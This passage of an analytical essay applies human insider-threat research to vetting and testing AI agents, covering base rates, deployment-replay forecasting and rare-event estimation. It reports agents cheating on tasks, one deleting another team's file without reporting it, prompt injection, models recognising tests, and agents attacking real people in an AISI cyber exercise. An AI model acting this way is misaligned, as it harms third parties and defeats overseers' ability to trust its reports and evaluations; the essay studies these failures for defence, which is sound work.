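| Leonid Smirnov, uranium thief | Yes, many years at the plant | None reported | There was none to use |
| Beant Singh, Indira Gandhi's long-serving guard | Yes, years of loyal service | Not in his service, but recent events gave one | Officials proposed moving Sikh guards away from her, and she refused |
| Satwant Singh, Gandhi's newly added guard | Little in that post | None reported, but the same events applied | The same proposal would have covered him |
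| Nidal Hasan, US Army psychiatrist | Yes, years in the Army | Yes, repeatedly | People saw it, but nobody stopped him |

In 1992 Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, Russia. It was one of the first well-documented thefts of material usable in a nuclear weapon. Bunn and Sagan include him among insiders who gave no sign of being untrustworthy until long after they were hired. His track record over years of service would have supported the wrong prediction that he could be trusted.

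Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered a military operation in June 1984 against Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Death threats followed, and her security staff brought in more guards to prepare for an attack from outside. Some officials suggested restricting Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but Gandhi objected that she could not call herself secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. On October 31, two of her Sikh bodyguards killed her: Beant Singh, who was her favourite guard, and Satwant Singh.

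The two guards had very different records, but they carried out the murder together. A rule that based trust on length of service would have restricted only the newcomer. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, a later set of training slides by Bunn and Sagan (2018), describes Beant Singh as loyal for years, until weeks before the assassination. His good record may therefore have been accurate but out of date. An AI agent's record can go out of date much faster, for instance as soon as the agent reads a row of data that contains a prompt injection.

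Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals purely for personal or political reasons. That lesson is easier to accept in hindsight. The proposed restriction would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect, though nearly all of them may have been loyal, and Indira Gandhi had a serious moral objection to it. The case for restricting a whole group is much stronger for copies of an AI model, because the copies share faults and can all be suspended without discriminating against innocent people.

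### Warnings that people saw and did not act on

Hasan's record contained many warnings. Over several years he defended Osama bin Laden and justified suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had also obtained his emails to a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. On November 5, 2009, Hasan opened fire on soldiers at Fort Hood in Texas, killing 13 people and wounding 29.

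Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain why so many people who knew about Hasan did so little. Removing an officer was slow and unpleasant, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim colleague for his political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to transfer from Walter Reed, an Army hospital, to Fort Hood, and his colleagues knew that if they kept quiet, other people would soon have to deal with him.

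The Army made this worse by keeping detailed files on each officer locally and destroying them when the officer moved. The evaluations that went with Hasan contained only yes-or-no answers and an overall rating for promotion, and all of them were positive. The San Diego office wanted an investigation, but the case belonged to a task force in Washington, where an official read the evaluations and decided that the emails were research. Nobody in Washington interviewed Hasan or spoke to his colleagues. Neither office followed his later emails, because each believed that the other was doing so.

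A company could easily repeat the mistake with an agent. Suppose one department sees its database agent try to delete the wrong table, blocks the command, and notes the incident in its own log. A second department then asks whether the agent is reliable and receives a summary showing that it completed 98% of its tasks. The agent now has a history, but the second department doesn't learn about the attempted deletion because it is recorded only in the first department's log.

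Bunn and Sagan acknowledge that Hasan's case was extreme, but they found the same reluctance elsewhere. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues, but apparently none of the union members did. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

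Sometimes an organisation ignores a reported warning because it is used to the behaviour. The best available evidence suggests that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Subordinates had reported that he behaved bizarrely and that they were afraid of him. In their slides, Bunn and Sagan attribute the lack of concern to his long-standing eccentricity, which had "immunized" the organisation against noticing anything wrong. Behaviour analytics can fail in the same way when worrying behaviour is already part of the baseline.

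Too many false alarms can also teach people to ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. The guards had apparently grown tired of investigating. They ignored even the sound of the protesters hammering on the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium, assuming it was construction work. These intruders were outsiders, but the base-rate calculation implies the same problem for anyone who has to review a thousand alarms to find nine real ones.

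### How a case becomes known

A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. An impostor passed four interviews and a background check at KnowBe4, so no employer can safely assume that these checks will keep impostors out. A case can also show the order in which things went wrong. At KnowBe4, the security software acted before the security team did.

Individual cases can't show how often newcomers do harm. Calculating that rate would require counting all the newcomers who received access, including those who did no harm and those whose harm nobody noticed. The known cases are a skewed sample because somebody had to discover each one and then decide to disclose it. Sjouwerman wrote in a follow-up post, quoted in Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024), that KnowBe4 could have kept quiet. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said the company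 would not have found the North Korean administrator if it hadn't been looking, according to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*. When Nisos telephoned the companies that were employing Jo and his teammates, most had no idea.

These cases may be skewed in either direction. Quick attacks may be over-represented because an attack in the first half hour makes a better story than three years of competent programming under a false name. But a careful thief may never be recorded as a case. Data from the monitored workplaces does not correct for this, because the researchers chose people they already suspected and then interfered with what those people could do.

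Nisos counted at least 166,893 job applications from one network of 22 operatives over roughly nine months. These led to at least 76 job offers, or about one for every 2,200 applications. The figures give some idea of how often this network got past employers' hiring checks, but they don't show how many of the resulting jobs ended in theft, how soon the theft came, or how often an honest applicant would have received an offer.

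Bunn and Sagan describe serious insider problems as relatively rare. They want nuclear operators to share detailed analyses of security incidents, as operators already do for safety incidents, so that sites can learn from each other's mistakes. More reports would reveal more ways security can fail, but a collection of only disasters makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Hasan's remarks seem decisive because readers know what he did next. The reports on him don't include a count of other officers who made alarming remarks and never hurt anyone.

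## What studies of insiders show about warning signs and vetting

Gathering more cases shows which warning signs recur, though it does not supply that missing count. In *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 acts of sabotage that insiders committed against American organisations between 1996 and 2002. The researchers began each case with the damage and worked backwards to when the insider first had the idea. They read court records and investigators' reports, interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police and prosecution agencies, and answered several hundred questions about each incident.

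Kowalski, Conway and colleagues (2008) used the same method in *Insider Threat Study: Illicit Cyber Activity in the Government Sector* to examine 36 incidents at government agencies. Most of these were fraud, such as clerks selling driving licences, and only nine were purely sabotage. Both studies belong to the same project and cover the same years, so they may share a few cases, but their results differ a good deal.

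### Saboteurs and fraudsters gave different warnings

| | Sabotage (49 incidents) | Government, mostly fraud (36 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| A specific event helped to trigger the act | 92% | 56% |
| The insider's behaviour had already concerned somebody | 80% | 43% |
| Other people saw the insider as disgruntled | 57% | 21% |
| The insider planned the act in advance | 62% | 88% |
| Somebody else knew of the insider's plans, intentions or activities | 31% | 58% |
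| The insider made a direct threat | 20% | 9% |
| The insider had authorised access at the time | 43% | 85% |

The saboteurs were mostly technical staff who wanted revenge. The most common trigger was losing their job (47%), followed by a dispute with an employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). When they attacked, 59% had already left the organisation. The behaviour that had worried people was often mundane, such as lateness, arguments with colleagues and poor work. Planning was noticeable in only 37% of the sabotage cases. In 27%, the insider had made technical preparations, such as installing a secret way back into the network or testing a logic bomb, which is code that does its damage later.

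Fraudsters have more reason than saboteurs to avoid attention. A clerk who makes money by selling licences needs to keep the job, and quarrelling with the supervisor would put it at risk. Kowalski and colleagues found that 84% of the government insiders had no recorded violation of their organisation's policies. A company that relied on the warning signs seen in saboteurs would have missed more than half of these insiders.

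The database agent resembles neither group, since it had no job to lose and no use for money.

### Administrator access and borrowed accounts

The findings on access are closer to an agent's situation, because few of the saboteurs had to earn privileged access gradually. Keeney and colleagues report that when the saboteurs were hired, 57% received system administrator access and another 33% received some other form of privileged access.

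Withdrawing administrators' access often failed to prevent sabotage. Of the saboteurs hired as administrators, 85% had lost their right to that access before they attacked. Some organisations had forgotten to close a departing employee's account. In 65% of the 26 cases with information on shared passwords, the organisation had not changed them after somebody left. An operator who withdraws an agent's permissions could make the same mistake by leaving a working password in a file the agent can read.

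In 60% of the sabotage cases, the insider compromised an account to carry out the attack, usually by using someone else's username and password or by secretly creating a new account. In 92% of those cases, the account had no suspicious activity before the first incident. A stolen account has its innocent owner's history and a new one has almost none, so a monitor watching either would have little more to go on than one watching the database agent at 9:04.

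Most organisations learned of the attack from its effects. They noticed something wrong with their data or systems in 63% of cases, and a system failed outright in 42%, with some overlap. Customers, supervisors and other people outside the security staff detected 71% of the incidents.

Backups did not always help, because some insiders stole or deleted them. One man was responsible for making backups, so he knew that the critical data he destroyed had none. A company that relies on backups to undo an agent's mistakes should keep those backups where the agent can't delete them.

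### Why 80% is not a prediction

In the sabotage study, Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of saboteurs had shown concerning behavior beforehand. Because they studied only saboteurs, we can't use this figure to estimate how likely an employee who behaves this way is to become one without also knowing how many harmless employees show the same warning signs.

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom will commit sabotage, and four of those five argue with colleagues or keep turning up late. If a fifth of the harmless employees do the same, about 2,000 people show warning signs, and only one in 500 of them is a saboteur. That is still four times the rate among all employees, which is one in 2,000. But if half the harmless employees sometimes argue or turn up late, the rate among people with warning signs is only 1.6 times the overall rate, and if 80% do, the two rates are the same.

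Looking for warning signs after the damage is known probably inflates the figure too. A colleague who knows that a man wiped the company's servers will search their memory for signs of trouble and recall an argument they would otherwise have forgotten. The way the researchers found cases may inflate the figure further. They used press reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges. A saboteur who hadn't quarrelled with anyone is a less obvious suspect, so may never enter such a sample. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may not be representative.

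The study is still good evidence that people often had something to notice before an act of sabotage, and that employers should deal with grievances and close accounts promptly. But a security team can't use it to decide whom to suspect.

CERT went on collecting cases for two decades, and the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court had convicted the insider or found them liable. The most common stressors were termination (375 incidents) and resignation (245), compared with 55 for a change of position within the organisation. The most common concerning behaviour was going to work for a competitor (89), followed by disgruntlement (57) and suspicious foreign travel (55).

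Thousands of insider cases still don't provide a comparison group. People who change jobs within an industry often go to work for a competitor, and nearly all of them steal nothing. Sixty times as many cases give a more precise estimate of what known insiders have in common, but they don't show how common those traits are among employees who do no harm.

*Our Approach*, a description of methods by behavioural scientists at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has terms for this difference. A "characteristic" is a pattern that recurs across known insiders. It becomes an "indicator" only when researchers have compared insiders with the wider workforce and found that it is more common among insiders. Heavy drinking and narcissism might turn up in dozens of case studies, but so many harmless people share these traits that neither helps to find an insider. MITRE calls a practical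 way of observing an indicator a "detector", and notes that some sound indicators have no detector yet.

### Studies that do have a comparison group

An experiment can supply the missing comparison directly. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes one from 2021, in which 150 employees searched for sensitive internal information on their company's live network, collected it and sent it out. One group had a harmless scenario, in which the information was for a government customer. Another had a nearly identical but malicious scenario, in which the information was going to a competitor. The rest had the same malicious scenario and were experts in cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded everyone's computer activity during the week of the task and the weeks before and after.

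This design tests whether people with bad intentions carry out the same task differently. MITRE reports that they do, and that the analysis found distinctive combinations of behaviours that could serve as indicators. But the fact sheet gives no error rates, so readers can't judge how well those combinations would work on ordinary staff. The malicious participants were also following instructions, with no grievance and no risk of prison.

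MITRE also reports that anomaly detection, including behaviour analytics, did not help detect insider risk. MITRE doesn't explain why in the fact sheet, but the study's design suggests a reason. Both the harmless and the malicious participants were doing something they didn't normally do, so looking for unusual behaviour could not distinguish them. The database agent's first deletions pose the same problem. Keeney and colleagues called anomaly detection tools expensive and "only minimally effective" in 2005, when the tools were much cruder.

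Liang and Biros (2016), in *Malicious Insiders*, compared 30 prominent insiders whom US courts had convicted of spying and similar offences with 30 randomly chosen founders of Fortune 500 companies. They chose founders because they assumed that nobody starts a company in order to attack it. They used software to search press reports, court documents and biographies for descriptions that matched the symptoms of psychiatric disorders.

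Disgruntlement did not distinguish people who attacked their employer from those who left to start a company. Of the 60 people, 50 had expressed dissatisfaction with a job, and roughly half of those 50 were founders. This is a reason for caution about one of the most commonly cited warning signs, although founders are an odd comparison group for ordinary employees.

The positive findings are less reliable. Liang and Biros identified antisocial personality disorder in 14 of the malicious insiders and 3 of the founders, but the symptoms they counted include breaking the law and repeated lying, both of which a convicted spy has done as part of spying. The combination of disgruntlement and narcissism appeared in five insiders and one founder, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

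### What a past record can predict

Police forces offer better evidence on vetting because they hire many people, keep disciplinary files and fire officers often enough for researchers to count. Forensic Magazine's *Study* describes research that followed 6,075 officers at more than 150 American agencies for up to five years. Officers with a record of misconduct in earlier jobs were more than six times as likely to be fired as those without one. Frequent job changes, bad credit, domestic violence and temper problems also predicted misconduct.

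Fyfe and Kane compared 1,543 New York City police officers who had lost their jobs for misconduct between 1975 and 1996 with a random sample of their police academy classmates. The dismissed officers were also more likely to have records of arrest, traffic violations and failure in other jobs.

These studies show that past conduct helps predict later misconduct. They avoid the main fault of the sabotage research because both include officers who did nothing wrong. The study of 6,075 officers also compared facts recorded before hiring with what happened later, so hindsight could not bias the warning signs.

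Vetting can miss most of the officers who are later fired, even when recruits with a bad record are six times as likely to be fired as those with a clean one. The dismissed officers in New York were less than 2% of the force over those two decades. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 recruits, 500 have a bad record. If 12% of those 500 and 2% of the other 9,500 are later fired, there will be 60 firings in the first group and 190 in the second. Refusing everyone with a bad record would prevent about a quarter of the firings, but it would also turn away 440 people who would have kept their jobs.

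Police misconduct is also much more common than espionage or sabotage, and much of it resembles the earlier misconduct that predicts it. For example, a reprimand for losing one's temper is fairly direct evidence about whether an officer will do so again, but much weaker evidence about whether someone will sell secrets.

### Why background checks fail

Bunn and Sagan give two reasons for not relying on background checks. First, the checks often miss existing signs of trouble, and even deeper scrutiny can fail, as it did when Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Second, even if the checks worked perfectly, a trustworthy employee could later become an insider threat through a change of heart or coercion.

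Their example of coercion is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, which should have protected the bank against one corrupt manager. The thieves took both managers' families hostage, forced the managers to help, and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Checking the managers' character would not have prevented the robbery, because the thieves used the managers' love for their families to coerce them.

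A prompt injection can similarly cause a well-tested agent to do harm. Asking a second copy of the same model to approve the deletion resembles the bank's two-manager rule, but it adds less protection than it seems to, because an instruction that works on one copy may well work on the other.

In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, a study for the US Department of Defense, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) considered whether to test people's personalities more thoroughly before hiring them. They reviewed the published research and interviewed nine experts on psychological assessment. They found solid evidence that personality and mental health are related to the risk of insider attacks, but judged it premature to screen all applicants. Only a small minority of people with the relevant traits ever become insider threats, and the tests require money and skilled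 staff. Applicants who want the job are also likely to misrepresent themselves.

Baweja and colleagues instead recommend starting with the highest-risk positions, such as those with access to sensitive information, and using tests with built-in checks for dishonest answers. They add that screening people only when they apply is not enough, because a person's risk changes over time. Both points carry over to agents fairly well. A company can't examine every agent exhaustively, but it can examine one that can delete customer orders more closely than one that books meeting rooms.

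### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, shows what happens when an employer uses an imperfect test to look for very rare offenders. It records physical reactions such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) analyzes a hypothetical population of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies.

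The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The National Research Council considered this better than a real polygraph could be expected to do in screening. The employer has to choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The first four rows below come from the council's table, and the last two follow from them.

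| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of passes who are spies | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. This is the same base-rate problem that occurs with alarms. With the other threshold, they would have to investigate only 41 people, but eight spies would keep their jobs and could cite the test they passed in their favor.

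The bottom row matters most to anyone deciding whether to trust a newcomer. Before any test, the chance that a given employee is a spy is one in 1,000. Passing with the threshold that limits false alarms only reduces it to one in 1,245, which is hardly any reassurance. The test still classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but declaring everybody loyal would be right 99.9% of the time. A vendor could therefore make a nearly worthless test for agents look impressive by advertising its overall accuracy.

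Real polygraph screening probably performs worse than the example. The 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy all tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. Screening has to use vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. When screening job applicants, the examiner must also guess at future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. Some people may beat the test by deliberately controlling their reactions, and a trained spy has the strongest motive to learn how.

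Doctors use imperfect tests to screen for uncommon diseases, but they normally have a more accurate test for the patients who screen positive. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. It concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees, and that any agency that used it should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. The council thought polygraphs might still deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, because people believe they work. Those benefits have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent.

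The arithmetic applies to any test that a company runs on agents, but wrongly rejecting an agent loses the company some time and money, while wrongly failing a loyal employee can ruin a career. A company can also repeat a test on an agent hundreds of times, each in a blank session, which nobody can do with a person.

Testing many copies of one model under the same conditions adds very little because the copies share faults. The company would learn more by testing the agent in a wider range of situations.

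### From human precursors to possible signs in an agent

Some human precursors have no plausible equivalent in a new agent. An agent doesn't get passed over for promotion, and nothing in its four minutes of work corresponds to the dismissals and disputes that set off most of the sabotage. The closest equivalent might be a message telling the agent that it is about to be replaced, but a company can keep such messages from an agent that is clearing out test data. Lateness and arguments don't work as warning signs either, because they only appear over a period of employment.

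Stated intent is more promising. Many agents write out their reasoning before they issue a command, so it can be checked even before the first action. In many of the sabotage and fraud cases, colleagues, friends or relatives knew something of the insider's plans, but people are often reluctant to report a colleague. A program can read all of an agent's reasoning, and that reluctance would not be a problem. Reasoning could also expose an honest mistake. If the database agent had written that the orders table contained only test data, a second program could have checked that claim against the table at 9:03. But written reasoning may leave out the real cause of an action, just as most of the saboteurs never made a direct threat.

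Preparation is a useful warning sign only when the harmful act requires it. An agent that searches for passwords it doesn't need, or tries to switch off its own logging, is worth investigating whatever its history. But Kowalski and colleagues found that 58% of the government insiders needed only their own usernames and passwords. The database agent likewise needed only the password the company had given it.

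That leaves the past record. A new agent has none of its own, but the records of other copies of its model can be used instead. In the police research, people's past misconduct predicted later misconduct, which is some reason to check those records. An earlier version's record is weaker evidence than a copy's, because further training may have removed old faults or added new ones.

In the table below, the evidence about people comes from the studies above, while every counterpart in an agent is an inference from it.

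| Human precursor | Evidence from people | Possible counterpart in an agent | Could it exist before the agent's first action? | Status of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance or life event | An event helped to trigger 92% of sabotage cases and 56% of government cases | No clear counterpart | No | Inference |
| Troubling conduct at work | 80% of saboteurs and 43% of government insiders, with no comparison group | Minor rule-breaking in earlier tasks | Not for a new agent, though other copies may have done it | Inference |
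| Stated intent | 20% of saboteurs and 9% of government insiders made a direct threat | Written reasoning that reveals a harmful aim or a false belief | Yes, if the agent writes its reasoning before it acts | Inference |
| Preparation | Planning was noticeable in 37% of sabotage cases | Probing for credentials or switching off logs | No, but it could come before the first harmful action | Inference |
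| Past record | Police officers with earlier misconduct were more than six times as likely to be fired | The record of other copies and earlier versions | Yes | Inference, with some support from AISI's repeated runs, where most unsanctioned actions came from one model |

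## What testing before deployment can and cannot rule out

A company can look for some of these signs before its agent has access to real systems. It can restore a copy of the orders database, ask the agent to delete the old test data, and check whether the real orders are still there. Even if the agent never deletes a real order in 3,000 such tests, that rules out less than one might expect.

### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

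Let p be the probability that the agent does harm in any one session. The chance that n independent sessions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a value of p would make a clean result very unlikely, the clean result is evidence against it. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the largest value that survives the tests satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so:

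p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes 3,000 tests without a harmful action, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, it would be expected to take 1,000 harmful actions in a million sessions. The true rate may well be zero, but lowering the bound to one harmful action in a million sessions would require about three million clean tests.

The bound assumes that the program grading the tests catches every harmful action. If it catches only half, the bound doubles.

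The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is a bigger problem. Suppose one real request in 50 is vague, such as "get rid of whatever we don't need", and the agent deletes real orders in half of those sessions. That is harm in 1% of all sessions, ten times the bound. If every test uses the same clear request, the agent can pass all 3,000 tests, or even three million, without revealing this failure.

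### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from usage records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These rates are forecasts that OpenAI can compare with what happens after release.

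The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. On average, the method predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they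 would match the previous model's, although it usually did better where rates had changed.

A company installing its first database agent has no earlier conversations to replay. When Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is encouraging for outsiders who want to test a chatbot, but WildChat contains nothing about this company's tables.

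Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots because what they do depends on the systems around them. If the test connects the unreleased model to a live database, it may cause the deletion that the company wants to predict. If the test leaves the database out, the agent has nothing realistic to work on. OpenAI has a second AI model simulate the tools' responses instead. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and asked an AI judge to pick the real session from each real and simulated pair. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what the judge would get by guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only network access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes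 a forecast based on replaying the company's internal coding traffic.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement at Nubank, a digital bank that tests its customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated sessions. Tools that only read information may stay live, but tools that change something are replaced with stand-ins that return made-up responses in the right format. The paper acknowledges that this leaves side effects untested. A stand-in would still record that the database agent had issued a command to delete real orders, which is the failure the company most needs to catch. It would not reveal that deleting a harmless-looking table of old accounts also removes every order linked to them. A restored copy of the database would show both, so a company that is able to make one should test on it.

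Replay also can't find failures too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A test normally records only whether the model did something harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating how likely a request was to produce harm, even when it didn't. They call this likelihood the request's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same request, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

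Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include riskier requests. Jones and colleagues found that if Q(n) is the highest elicitation probability among n requests, −ln Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 has an exponent of −2.25, or a chance of about 1 in 180, and the riskiest in 100,000 has a chance of about 1 in 50. A company could see no harm in all 1,000 tests and still learn that a deployment a hundred times larger would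 probably include a dangerous request. The actual method fits the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test set.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were very wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

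These results come from older Claude models giving single replies. Using the method on the database agent would take much more computation because each sample is a whole session of commands. Measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance for each of 1,000 tasks could take ten million sessions. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. The forecast can extend to rarer examples of the kinds of request in the test set, but not to a kind that nobody included. Several groups have since adapted other rare-event methods to language models, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

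### What a cheating rate says about deleting a table

Some misbehaviour is common enough to measure directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. These differences are large enough to matter to a company choosing between the models.

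Cheating here means finding a shortcut that satisfies whoever scores the work without doing the job properly. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This closely resembles what the database agent did, and it may have been one-shot harm if the team had no other copy.

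A lot of cheating does no lasting damage. An agent that alters a test so that its own code passes wastes somebody's time, but a programmer can restore the test. Many single actions that cause harm also involve no cheating, such as deleting an orders table in the mistaken belief that it contains test data, or following an injected instruction.

The website Reward Hacking in the Wild gives a rough idea of the overlap. Its *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users posted about agents. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking, the usual technical term for this kind of cheating. A complaint can have both labels, but at least 405 of the destructive ones, nearly two-thirds, were not labelled as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, so this is weak evidence.

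A low cheating rate could still be informative if models that cheat on small things also tend to do worse things. Cawley (2026) quotes this argument in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It has some support, as Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misaligned behaviour, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to keep an agent away from live data, but nobody can convert a cheating rate of 0.8% into a probability that the agent will delete real orders.

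GPT-6.2 Astra may also cheat much more often in some scenarios than it does on average. If all of its cheating happened in one of the 25 scenarios, its rate there would be 20%, which would be a serious problem for a company whose work resembled that scenario.

### Agents that recognise a test

Forecasts and cheating rates are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real use as it does in tests. Williams and colleagues showed recorded sessions to GPT-5.2 and asked it to tell tests from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of sessions from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a session was a test. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests at close to the rate for real ones, which is a strong argument for using replay in testing.

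The model seldom mentioned that it was being tested while it was working. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, it wrote this in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the test. An agent's failure to mention that it is being tested is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't tell.

An agent that recognises a test could behave better because it knows it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that nothing around it is real. The second possibility became a practical concern in July 2026, when agents in AISI's cybersecurity test took unsanctioned action against real people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, it wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reported in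 October that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether the agent would have stopped its attack if it had known that its target was real. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, so the researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation without internet access. It carried on with the attack in every run they observed, even after 16 such additions.

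Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it had enough information to recognize the harm. When the researchers stopped the task and asked it about the attack, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they gave the right answer when asked. Asking an agent what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work.

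A direct prohibition reduced attacks more than facts about the target did. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large improvement, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an irreversible action. They note that an operator would normally put such a rule in the agent's instructions, but they did not test whether that would work better.

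They also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see how often each would attempt to complete an attack on somebody outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempt to complete the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
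| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

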